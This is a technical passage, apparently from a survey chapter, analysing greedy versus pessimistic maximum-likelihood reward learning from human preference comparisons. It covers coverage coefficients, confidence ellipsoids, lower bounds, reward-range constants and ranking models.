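The estimated rewards of $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_4$ are $\hat\theta_1+\hat\theta_2$, $\hat\theta_1$, $0$ and $\hat\theta_2$. The estimate for $a_1$ exceeds that for $a_4$ by $\hat\theta_1$, and the estimate for $a_2$ exceeds that for $a_3$ by the same amount. If $\hat\theta_1$ is positive, the greedy policy therefore picks $a_1$ or $a_2$, whatever the other $n-1$ labels are. It loses 1 if it picks $a_1$ and 1.1 if it picks $a_2$.

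For large $n$ the expected loss is thus about $0.269\times 1\approx 0.27$. It is slightly higher for small $n$ because $\hat\theta_2$ sometimes has the wrong sign too, which adds 0.1 to the loss when that happens. The expected loss is about 0.31 at $n=10$ and 0.28 at $n=500$.

The expected loss is at least 0.26 for every $n>1$, but Zhu and colleagues state a weaker lower bound of 0.1. They round the probability of the wrong label down to 0.26 and multiply it by 0.5, their lower bound on the probability that $a_2$ wins more than 45% of its comparisons with $a_1$, which gives 0.13. The factor of 0.5 is unnecessary because the argument only needs $\hat\theta_1$ to be positive. After a wrong label, the limit on the length of $\theta$ can make $\hat\theta_1$ negative only if the number of comparisons $a_1$ wins against $a_2$ exceeds 80% of the total by at least about one, and the probability of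 that is at most about 2%. This calculation also fills a gap, because the theorem covers every $n>1$ but the printed proof relies on a step for $n>500$.

### Why the estimate looks accurate

Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with $n$ from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size. They measured the parameter error in the norm weighted by the data,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}=\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top\Sigma_{\mathcal D}(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)},$$

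which is the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward differences in the dataset. This error fell as $n$ grew, but the greedy policy's loss did not. A pessimistic policy computed from the same estimates had a loss that fell towards zero.

The reason is visible when one writes out the squared norm:

$$\frac{(\hat\theta_1+1)^2}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,(\hat\theta_2-0.1)^2.$$

The estimate $\hat\theta_1$ never approaches −1. For large $n$ it is about 1.36 after the wrong label and about −1.46 after the right one. But its error has a weight of $1/n$, because it affects one comparison in $n$. After the wrong label, the error contributes about $2.36/\sqrt n$ to the norm, which is 0.75 at $n=10$ and 0.11 at $n=500$.

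Coverage coefficients explain why this small error leads to a large loss. Write $\phi(\pi)$ for the average features of a policy. In the split of the suboptimality from the first section, the middle part is at most zero, and the other two combine into

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\le\big\langle\theta^\star-\hat\theta,\;\phi(\pi^\star)-\phi(\hat\pi)\big\rangle\le\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}\cdot\big\|\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1/2}\big(\phi(\pi^\star)-\phi(\hat\pi)\big)\big\|_2.$$

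The last factor measures how well the data determine the difference between the best policy and the greedy one. The inverse leaves out the unused third feature. Between $a_4$ and $a_1$ this factor is $\sqrt n$, while the parameter error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so their product stays constant and the bound does not improve as $n$ grows.

The same factor is only $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, or about 1, between $a_4$ and $a_3$. Zhu and colleagues omit the square root, which does not affect the argument. The data therefore determine the best action's advantage over $a_3$ almost perfectly, even though no labeller saw $a_4$. The greedy policy fails even though single-policy coverage holds with $a_3$ as the reference point. Pessimism with the same reference point avoids $a_1$ and $a_2$ because their penalties do not shrink as $n$ grows.

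### How far the result reaches

The theorem states that there is a four-action bandit and a sampling distribution for which the greedy policy fails at every $n>1$. In the proof, however, the share of comparisons between $a_2$ and $a_3$ is $1/n$, so the distribution changes with $n$. A larger dataset contains more comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ but still only one of $a_2$ with $a_3$.

When the data include several comparisons of $a_2$ with $a_3$, the estimate $\hat\theta_1$ has the wrong sign only if most of those labels are wrong. The probabilities for large $n$ are as follows.

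| Comparisons of $a_2$ with $a_3$ | Probability that $\hat\theta_1$ is positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 11 | 4.8% |
| 21 | 1.1% |

If 1% of comparisons were between $a_2$ and $a_3$, a dataset of 2,100 labels would contain about 21 such comparisons, and the greedy policy would rarely choose $a_1$ or $a_2$.

More generally, the MLE is consistent under any fixed sampling distribution that covers every direction in which the actions' features differ. Zhu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the average loss that the MLE minimizes equals the unavoidable noise in the labels plus a KL divergence between the true and modelled choice probabilities. With full coverage, the divergence is zero only at the true parameter. The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in every direction, and they also give its limiting distribution. If there are finitely many actions and one is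 clearly best, the greedy policy therefore picks it with probability approaching 1.

A fixed distribution that leaves out a comparison can cause a failure that more data won't fix. Suppose labellers only ever compare $a_1$ with $a_2$. Every permitted value of $\theta_1$ then fits equally well, and Zhu and colleagues allow the MLE to be any of the best-fitting parameters. If the MLE has a positive $\theta_1$, the loss is at least 1 at every sample size. The shortest best-fitting parameter has a slightly negative $\theta_1$ whenever $\hat\theta_2$ is positive, in which case the greedy policy chooses $a_4$ by luck.

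It would be a mistake to dismiss the theorem because its design changes with $n$. A guarantee that holds for every distribution has to hold at a given $n$ for distributions in which some informative comparison has appeared only once. The bandits that Rashidinejad and colleagues used against the greedy rule likewise differ from one sample size to the next. And a real dataset has a fixed size. If it contains ten harmful features like the first one, each in a single comparison that should go against it by a reward difference of 1, the probability of at least one wrong label is

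$$1-0.731^{10}\approx 0.96.$$

A greedy policy that can choose any of these rare features will almost certainly find one whose estimated value has the wrong sign. More data fixes this only if it adds comparisons involving those features without introducing new rare features at the same rate.

But the theorem proves a separation using only one instance. It shows that no guarantee based on single-policy coverage alone can hold for the greedy policy, and that such a guarantee is possible for a pessimistic one. Neither the theorem nor the simulation, which uses the same example, measures how often the greedy policy fails on typical problems.

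The greedy policy can even do better than a pessimistic one when losses are averaged over problems. Suppose that $\theta^\star$ is equally likely to be $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$ or $(1,\,0.1,\,-1.1)$, so that the first feature may be harmful or valuable. The single label is right 73% of the time in both cases, and for large $n$ the greedy policy loses about 0.27 on average. A pessimistic policy that always avoids $a_1$ and $a_2$ loses nothing in the first case and 1 in the second, so it loses 0.5 on average.

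*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reports that, with observed rewards, a greedy policy performed better on average than a pessimistic one that subtracted an uncertainty penalty from the same reward estimate. The comparison used synthetic bandit problems drawn from a prior distribution. This result is expected in a Bayesian setting. If the estimate for each action is its expected reward given the data and a correct prior, then choosing the action with the largest estimate maximizes average reward by definition. Pessimism protects against the worst problem in a class and doesn't need a prior, but it can lower average reward.

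Zhu and colleagues connect their theorem to a 2022 experimental finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that the true reward first rose and then fell as policies were optimized against a learned reward model. The four-action example shows one way a learned reward can mislead an optimizer, but it has no training process, only a final policy that maximizes the estimated reward exactly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually fine-tune an existing model instead. Whether a KL penalty towards that model prevents the failure is a separate question.

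### When greedy optimization is safe

The bound on the greedy policy's loss also gives a positive result. Suppose that the coverage factor in it is at most $\Lambda$ whichever policy the greedy learner ends up choosing. The parameter error in the data-weighted norm is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ with high probability, where $d$ is the number of features, so

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\lesssim\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

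The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constants, which depend on the range of the rewards, and the term for the failure probability $\delta$. No pessimism is necessary. In the four-action example, $\Lambda$ is at least $\sqrt n$, which cancels the improvement from more data.

If half of the comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_2$ and half are between $a_2$ and $a_3$, the factor $\Lambda$ is 2 at every sample size. With 42 labels split this way, the greedy policy has an expected loss of about 0.05, mostly from confusing $a_3$ with $a_4$. Under the original design, its expected loss would be about 0.31 with 42 labels and still about 0.27 with a million.

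Zhu and colleagues make the same point about MDPs in which labellers compare two actions by the total reward that would follow if the agent acted optimally afterwards. If the data cover all feature directions well, the greedy policy performs well. Pessimism is harder to apply here than in a bandit because it requires a lower bound on the value of every candidate policy, and the labels only provide a confidence bound for the value of optimal behaviour.

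Huang and colleagues note that the amount of data a greedy learner requires grows with the all-policy density-ratio coefficient $\max_{\pi\in\Pi}C^\pi$. Collecting data at random can keep this coefficient small. Jiang and Xie note that choosing actions uniformly limits the density ratio to the number of actions (at most 4 with four actions), and that operators of contextual bandit systems often add a little random exploration to keep their data useful. A language model has so many possible responses that this bound is too large to be useful in practice.

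### Coverage only where the class could choose

The all-policy coefficient is larger than necessary. A greedy policy can only choose actions that some reward function in the class ranks first, so poor coverage of the other actions can't worsen its performance. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound from this observation and notes that Chen and Jiang considered a similar restriction in 2019.

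Let $\mathcal A_{\mathcal R}(s)$ be the set of actions that at least one reward function in $\mathcal R$ ranks first in state $s$, counting ties. The restricted coefficient is

$$C_{\mathcal R}^{\infty}=\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\left[\max_{a\in\mathcal A_{\mathcal R}(s)}\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

Next, let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the error $\hat r(s,a)-r^\star(s,a)$ minus its average over the reference policy's responses to $s$. The subtraction removes any constant offset for each prompt. If the mean squared value of $\Delta$ under the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon^2$, the two policies satisfy

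$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi_{\mathrm{greedy}})\le 2\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\mathcal R}^{\infty}-1},\qquad \mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi_{\mathrm{pess}})\le 2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}-1}.$$

The pessimistic policy here is the deterministic policy that maximizes the estimated value minus $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi-1}$, where $C^\pi$ is the averaged density ratio from the previous section. The reward class needs to contain the true reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

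The proof for the greedy policy starts from the fact that both the best response and the greedy one belong to $\mathcal A_{\mathcal R}(s)$. The loss at a prompt is therefore at most twice the largest $|\Delta(s,a)|$ in that set. Because $\Delta$ averages to zero under the reference policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\Delta(s,a)|\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}-1}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\Delta(s,a')^2\big]}.$$

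Averaging over prompts and applying the same inequality again gives the bound. The error in the estimated value of each policy $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi-1}$. By the usual argument for lower confidence bounds, the pessimistic policy's value then falls short of the best policy's value by at most twice the best policy's penalty.

Take the earlier example in which the reference policy gives its three responses with probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001.

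| Policy | Situation | Coefficient | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Some reward in the class ranks the rare response first | 1,000 | $63\,\varepsilon$ |
| Greedy | No reward ranks the rare response first, but some rank the occasional one first | 10.1 | $6.0\,\varepsilon$ |
| Pessimistic | The occasional response is best | 10.1 | $6.0\,\varepsilon$ |
| Pessimistic | The common response is best | 1.11 | $0.67\,\varepsilon$ |

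If $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, ruling out the rare response reduces the data the greedy guarantee requires by a factor of about 110. The greedy bound then equals the pessimistic bound if the occasional response is best, but it is still much larger if the common response is best.

The restricted coefficient improves on the ordinary one only if we know enough about the reward to exclude badly covered responses in advance. For every response, a flexible reward class, such as a large neural network, may contain a function that ranks it first, and then the restricted coefficient is no smaller than the ordinary one. If an excluded response is actually the best, the bound no longer applies.

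Lee and colleagues derive values of $\varepsilon$ for data with numerical scores, where each of $N_x$ prompts has $N_a\ge2$ scored responses. For a finite class, fitting the differences between scores for the same prompt gives, up to constants,

$$\varepsilon^2\lesssim\left(\frac{F^2}{N_x}+\frac{\sigma_0^2+F R_{\max}}{N_xN_a}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal R|}{\delta},$$

where $F$ bounds the functions in the class, $R_{\max}$ bounds the scores and $\sigma_0^2$ bounds the variance of their noise. Scoring more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term, so the guarantee also requires many different prompts.

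They leave the Bradley-Terry model to future work, but the step from $\varepsilon$ to the policy's loss does not depend on the type of label. When both responses in each comparison are independent draws from the reference policy, the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences is twice the mean square of $\Delta$, so a bound on that error for the MLE gives a value for $\varepsilon$.

These bounds can't explain the four-action example, where the best action never appears in the data and both coefficients are infinite. The same idea works there with feature-based coverage. If the learner knew in advance that the first feature lowers the reward by at least 0.1, it could restrict the class to $\theta_1\le-0.1$, where no reward function ranks $a_1$ or $a_2$ first. A wrong label on the single comparison would then move $\hat\theta_1$ only to −0.1. The greedy policy would choose between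 $a_3$ and $a_4$, and the data determine their difference in reward well.

Where coverage is good enough for both methods, the greedy policy is easier to compute because it doesn't require the reference policy's probabilities or a usable value of $\varepsilon$. Lee and colleagues point out that their pessimistic policy requires both. When a class fitted directly to the scores can't represent the true reward, $\varepsilon$ includes an approximation error that the learner doesn't know, and a worst-case substitute may be too crude to help.

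## Pessimistic maximum likelihood with linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues repair the greedy policy with an algorithm called pessimistic MLE. It fits the same maximum likelihood parameter $\hat\theta$, but scores each policy by its lowest value under any parameter close to $\hat\theta$ and returns the policy with the highest score.

### The algorithm

The reward is again linear in known features, $r_\theta(s,a)=\langle\theta,\phi(s,a)\rangle$, and the theory treats these features as fixed. In practice, developers often put a small linear layer on a language model's final hidden state, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, but reward training can also change that hidden state.

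Suppose that every feature vector has length at most $L$ and every permitted parameter has length at most $B$. Let $z_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[\phi(s,\pi(s))]-v$ be the policy's average features minus the reference vector, and let $M=\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I$, so that the coverage coefficient from before is $C_{\mathrm{lin}}^\pi=\|M^{-1/2}z_\pi\|_2$. The confidence set contains the permitted parameters that satisfy

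$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top M(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\beta^2,\qquad \beta=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\gamma$ depends on the range of the rewards. The inequality describes an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$ that is narrow in directions where the compared responses often differed and long in directions where they rarely did.

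The score of a policy is its lowest value in the ellipsoid, which has a closed form:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_\theta\,\langle\theta,z_\pi\rangle=\langle\hat\theta,z_\pi\rangle-\beta\,C_{\mathrm{lin}}^\pi.$$

The formula follows from writing $\theta=\hat\theta-M^{-1/2}w$ with $\|w\|_2\le\beta$, which makes the value $\langle\hat\theta,z_\pi\rangle-\langle w,M^{-1/2}z_\pi\rangle$. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the subtracted term is at most $\beta\|M^{-1/2}z_\pi\|_2$, and it reaches this maximum when $w$ points in the direction of $M^{-1/2}z_\pi$. The formula ignores the limit $B$ on the length of $\theta$. Where that limit cuts off part of the ellipsoid, the true minimum is higher, so the formula is only more pessimistic than necessary.

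The penalty applies to the policy's average features, so errors can cancel between prompts. Suppose there are two equally common prompts and the weight of one feature is very uncertain. If that feature is $+1$ in the policy's response to one prompt and $-1$ in its response to the other, an error in the weight doesn't change the policy's value, and the formula adds no penalty for it. A separate penalty at each prompt would be easier to compute, because the learner could choose each response separately. But the average of these penalties is always at least as large as the penalty on the average features, and in this example it would be large even though the uncertain weight doesn't affect the policy's value.

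Zhu and colleagues suggest $\lambda=(d+\log(1/\delta))/(B^2\gamma^2n)$, which makes the two terms in $\beta$ equal. With this choice, if $z_\pi$ has length $u$ and points in a direction that no comparison covers, the penalty is $\sqrt2\,CBu$ at every sample size. When $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is invertible, $\lambda$ can be zero.

### Why the ellipsoid contains the true parameter

The proof combines a lower bound on the curvature of the loss with an upper bound on its slope at the true parameter. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the negative log-likelihood divided by $n$, let $x^i$ be the feature difference in comparison $i$, and let $p_i=\sigma(\langle\theta^\star,x^i\rangle)$ be the true probability that $y^i=1$. Differentiating gives

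$$\nabla\ell(\theta^\star)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y^i-p_i)\,x^i,\qquad \nabla^2\ell(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'(\langle\theta,x^i\rangle)\,x^i(x^i)^\top.$$

The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma'(t)=1/(2+e^t+e^{-t})$. It equals $1/4$ at $t=0$ and falls roughly like $e^{-|t|}$. A difference between two feature vectors has length at most $2L$, so $|\langle\theta,x^i\rangle|\le 2LB$ and the slope is at least

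$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}.$$

The curvature of the loss is therefore at least $\gamma\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ in every direction. Let $u=\hat\theta-\theta^\star$. A second-order expansion around $\theta^\star$, together with the fact that $\hat\theta$ has the smallest loss, yields

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,u^\top\Sigma_{\mathcal D}u\;\le\;-\langle\nabla\ell(\theta^\star),u\rangle\;\le\;\|M^{-1/2}\nabla\ell(\theta^\star)\|_2\,\|M^{1/2}u\|_2.$$

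The gradient at the true parameter is an average of independent noise terms. Each $y^i-p_i$ has mean zero and variance at most $1/4$, so the expected value of $\|M^{-1/2}\nabla\ell(\theta^\star)\|_2^2$ is at most $d/(4n)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a concentration inequality bounds this squared norm by a quantity of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$. With $\lambda=0$, dividing both sides by $\|M^{1/2}u\|_2$ gives an error of typical size at most $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$. A positive $\lambda$ adds the term $\lambda B^2$, because $u$ has length at most $2B$.

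Only the labels are random in this argument. The compared pairs can come from any distribution, as long as the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the labels.

If the reward is instead a nonlinear function of $\theta$, its second derivatives enter the curvature of the loss and can make the curvature negative. Zhu and colleagues extend the lemma to smooth nonlinear rewards, but their bound then contains a term that is proportional to the size of those second derivatives and does not shrink with more data.

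### From the confidence set to the policy

The suboptimality bound follows from the same kind of three-part split as for the greedy policy. Let $J_v(\pi)=\langle\theta^\star,z_\pi\rangle$ be the true value minus the constant $\langle\theta^\star,v\rangle$, which cancels in any difference between policies. Then

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J_v(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)}_{\text{underestimate at the best policy}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{at most zero}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J_v(\hat\pi)}_{\text{at most zero}}.$$

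The middle part is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. The last part is the overestimate at the learned policy, which ruined the greedy rule. Here it is at most zero whenever the ellipsoid contains $\theta^\star$, because $\hat J(\hat\pi)$ is then a minimum over a set that includes the true parameter. The first part equals $\langle\theta^\star-\hat\theta,z_{\pi^\star}\rangle+\beta C_{\mathrm{lin}}^{\pi^\star}$, and the inner product is itself at most $\beta C_{\mathrm{lin}}^{\pi^\star}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

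$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\le 2\beta\,C_{\mathrm{lin}}^{\pi^\star}.$$

The bound does not include the learned policy's own coverage. If that coverage is poor, the penalty has already lowered the policy's score, but that score was still the highest.

The proof uses only that $\pi^\star$ was available to choose, so the same argument works for any policy. On the same event, $J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\pi)-2\beta C_{\mathrm{lin}}^\pi$ holds simultaneously for all policies $\pi$.

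### The four-action example again

In the example where the greedy policy fails, $a_3$ has the zero feature vector and can serve as the reference point, $v=\phi(a_3)$. Without the unused third feature, $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is diagonal with entries $1/n$ and $(n-1)/n$. The coverage norm is $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$ for the best action $a_4$, $\sqrt n$ for $a_2$, and $\sqrt{n+n/(n-1)}$ for $a_1$.

For large $n$, a confidence set of radius $5/\sqrt n$ contains the true parameter with a probability of about 98% in this example. The penalty on $a_4$ is $5/\sqrt{n-1}$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, while the penalties on $a_1$ and $a_2$ stay at about 5. The table shows the scores when the single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ favors the worse action and $\hat\theta_2$ equals its true value of 0.1.

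| Action | Estimate | Coverage norm, $n=1{,}000$ | Penalty, $n=1{,}000$ | Score, $n=1{,}000$ | Score, $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1.46 | 31.64 | 5.00 | −3.54 | −3.54 |
| $a_2$ | 1.36 | 31.62 | 5.00 | −3.64 | −3.64 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | 0.10 | 1.0005 | 0.158 | −0.06 | 0.05 |

With 1,000 comparisons, the pessimistic policy picks $a_3$ and loses 0.1, while the greedy policy picks $a_1$ and loses 1. With 10,000 comparisons, the pessimistic policy picks $a_4$ and loses nothing. Enforcing the limit on the length of $\theta$ would raise the scores of $a_1$ and $a_2$ to around −1.4 but would change neither choice.

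The result depends on the reference vector. A common rule of thumb is to use the most frequent feature vector in the data, which here is $v=\phi(a_2)$ because $a_2$ appears in every comparison. Relative to $a_2$, only $a_1$ is well covered, and $a_3$ and $a_4$ have penalties of about 5. The pessimistic policy then usually picks $a_2$ with 1,000 comparisons and $a_1$ with 10,000, even if the single label is correct. It loses at least 1 every time, whereas the greedy policy loses about 0.27 on average.

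This doesn't contradict the theorem, because with $v=\phi(a_2)$ the coverage norm of $a_4$ is about $\sqrt n$, so the bound for that comparator does not shrink as $n$ grows. The theorem only guarantees that the policy will do about as well as $a_1$. In effect, the algorithm penalizes departures from $v$, so $v$ should represent behaviour that the developer has some reason to find acceptable, and frequency in the dataset is a weak reason.

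### A matching lower bound

No other algorithm can improve much on the dependence on coverage, dimension and sample size. Zhu and colleagues prove that, given $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and enough data, every learner has a loss at least of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem where the best policy's coverage norm, with $v=0$, is at most $\Lambda$.

Their construction has $S=d/3$ equally common prompts, each with three responses and its own features. At every prompt, $a_3$ has reward 0 and $a_2$ has reward $1/d+\Delta$. The reward of $a_1$ is either $1/d$ or $1/d+2\Delta$, so $a_1$ is either worse or better than $a_2$ by $\Delta$. Choosing one of these two rewards at each prompt gives $2^S$ problems. Labellers compare $a_1$ with $a_3$ in only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of cases and $a_2$ with $a_3$ in the rest. If $a_1$ is best at every prompt, the coverage norm is $\Lambda/\sqrt2$.

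Only $m=2n/(S\Lambda^2)$ comparisons at each prompt are informative about $a_1$. Changing the reward of $a_1$ by $2\Delta$ changes the probability of each of these labels by at most $\Delta/2$. If $\Delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$, that change is about the size of the random variation in the labels, so no learner can reliably tell which of the two rewards $a_1$ has. By Assouad's lemma, a standard tool for lower bounds, any learner will therefore get this wrong at a constant fraction of the $S$ prompts, on average, in at least one of the $2^S$ problems. Each error adds $\Delta$ to the loss at its prompt, so the overall loss is of order $\Delta$, which is of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$.

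Under the theorem, $n\ge Cd\Lambda^2$ is enough data, but the proof also assumes $\Delta<1/(6d)$. With the proof's choice $\Delta=\Lambda\sqrt{S/n}$, this requires $n>12d^3\Lambda^2$. A more careful bound on the length of $\theta$ would reduce the power of $d$ from three to two, which is still higher than the theorem's power of one.

The upper and lower bounds match only when the reward range is fixed. The lower-bound problems have $L=B=1$, and no factor of $1/\gamma$ appears in the result.

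### The cost of a large reward range

The radius of the ellipsoid is proportional to $1/\gamma$, so the sample size in the guarantee is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$. The lemma of Zhu and colleagues defines $\gamma$ with the exponent $LB$, but its proof gives $2LB$. Their theorem on split rankings, which covers the same problem when each ranking has two responses, also uses $2LB$. The exponent $LB$ is valid if feature differences, and not only features, have length at most $L$.

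| $LB$ | $1/\gamma$ with exponent $LB$ | $1/\gamma$ with exponent $2LB$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 56.6 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,028 |
| 10 | 22,028 | 485,000,000 |

At $LB=5$, the larger exponent multiplies the required sample size by about 21,000. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same linear reward for an objective with a KL penalty. It sets $L=1$ and defines $\gamma$ with the exponent $B$, although two features of length 1 can be a distance of 2 apart.

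These factors are too large to omit as constants. Jiang and Xie make this point about terms that are exponential in the horizon, which are hidden when a result gives only the error's dependence on the sample size. For comparisons of whole trajectories, the exponent in $\gamma$ is $2HLB$, so it also grows with the number of steps. In the four-action example, $L=\sqrt2$ and $B=2$ give $1/\gamma\approx288$. With $C=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem's radius at $n=1{,}000$ is about 22, whereas 0.158 was sufficient above. Using the theorem's radius, the algorithm would keep choosing $a_3$ over $a_4$ until it had about 50 million comparisons.

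The factor $1/\gamma$ is large partly because the proof's curvature bound allows for the largest reward difference that any permitted parameter could produce, which may far exceed the differences that are actually possible. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions whose rewards are unrelated and lie between 0 and $R$. The exponent in its $\gamma$ is $R\sqrt{SA}$, which is 10 for ten states, ten actions and $R=1$. But the paper's algorithm limits every estimated reward to between $-R$ and $R$, so no estimated difference exceeds $2R$. Using $2R$ as the exponent lowers $1/\gamma$ from 22,028 to 9.5 in this example.

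The proof also assumes every label is as noisy as possible, although a pair with very unequal rewards gets the same label nearly every time. For large $n$, the limiting distribution of the MLE gives an error of at most about $\sqrt{d/(\gamma n)}$, so the required sample size grows like $1/\gamma$ instead of $1/\gamma^2$.

For some datasets, no offline algorithm can avoid the remaining exponential factor, because the informative comparisons are missing. Suppose that two strong responses have rewards of 10 and 11, and that labellers compare each of them 500 times with a weak response of reward 0. With the weak response as the reference point, both strong responses have a coverage norm of only $\sqrt2$. Yet with a probability of about 97% the weak response never wins, and the labels then contain no useful information about which strong response is better. Ordering the two correctly with 99%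 probability takes roughly 400,000 comparisons of each with the weak response. If labellers compared the strong responses directly, 23 labels would be enough.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, address the problem in the online setting, where the learner can request new labels. They note that large reward differences are common in practice, for example when a question has a unique correct answer. In each round, their algorithm, SE-POPO, compares new responses with those of a fixed opponent policy, and the policy it learns becomes the opponent for the next round. Their key lemma shows that if a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward from the best response is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in the probability of beating the opponent, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward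 range. A stronger opponent therefore keeps the labels informative, and the number of samples grows polynomially with $R_{\max}$. The method depends on choosing the comparisons, so it doesn't carry over to a fixed dataset.

### Rankings of several responses

Labellers often rank $K$ responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller first picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $a_{(1)},\dots,a_{(K)}$ is the ranking from best to worst, its probability is

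$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r^\star(s,a_{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r^\star(s,a_{(j)})}}.$$

For three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the correct ranking has probability $0.665\times0.731\approx0.49$.

One can fit the reward by maximizing this full likelihood. Alternatively, one can split each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model to them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Splitting gives a consistent estimate because under the Plackett-Luce model the order of any two responses follows the Bradley-Terry model. But the pairs from one ranking are not independent, since if $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, then $a$ must beat $c$.

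Zhu and colleagues prove that pessimism works with both estimators. Their radius for the full likelihood contains an extra factor of $K^2$, which they attribute to a loose analysis. With large samples, the full likelihood has smaller variance. They also simulated both methods with $K=4$ and $K=9$, using random three-dimensional features and 10 to 500 rankings. The full likelihood had smaller error as the sample grew, and the gap was wider for $K=9$.

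We can calculate the gap exactly for equally good responses with unrelated rewards. The table shows how many independent comparisons, each between a random pair of the $K$ responses, are as informative as one ranking in large samples.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Value with the full likelihood | Value after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
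| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting the rankings into pairs loses little information here, about 6% for four responses and 12% for nine. Treating the pairs as independent when computing the confidence set is a much worse mistake. For nine responses, it would understate the variance by a factor of 3.3 and make the ellipsoid too small to justify the penalty. The radius Zhu and colleagues give avoids this error because it depends on the number of rankings. They use the same choice model for expert demonstrations, where the expert picks one trajectory from all possible ones.

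*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) fits the full likelihood to a vision-language model's rankings of robot behaviour, on the grounds that splitting a ranking into pairs discards its joint structure. Splitting has the advantage of requiring only that the Bradley-Terry model hold for each pair. The full likelihood requires the whole ranking to follow the Plackett-Luce model, and that assumption could fail if labellers order the worst responses carelessly.

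People can only rank a few items reliably, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of no more than seven. Before collecting a dataset, developers can choose which responses to show labellers. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) does this with a D-optimal design, which picks the queries that minimise the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. One hundred responses form about 3.9 million groups of four, so the paper's algorithm searches over random subsets of the groups.

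### Ratings or comparisons

Labellers could instead rate each response on an absolute scale. Ratings provide direct information about a response's reward, so learning from them requires neither a reference vector nor a connected comparison graph. Ji and colleagues examine whether comparisons have a statistical advantage that makes up for these two requirements.

In their model, a response with true reward $r$ receives the rating $h(r,\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is normally distributed noise. The average rating $\bar h(r)$ increases with $r$, so responses with higher true rewards get higher ratings on average, even if bias distorts the scale. For instance, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\bar h(r)=r^2$, labellers on average underrate every response whose reward is strictly between 0 and 1.

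Their first result is that pessimism can fail on ratings. They construct bandits in which the best action makes up half of the data, yet a lower-confidence-bound rule has a constant loss however large the dataset is. The rule's penalty uses only the variance of the ratings and grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions. This is enough for normal noise, but if the noise behaves like the square of a normal variable, the largest error among many rarely rated actions grows like the logarithm itself and exceeds the penalty. If the shape of the noise is known, a larger penalty can avoid the failure. Comparison labels don't have this problem because they are always 0 or 1. Neither do ratings on a bounded scale, such as one to five stars, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid penalty.

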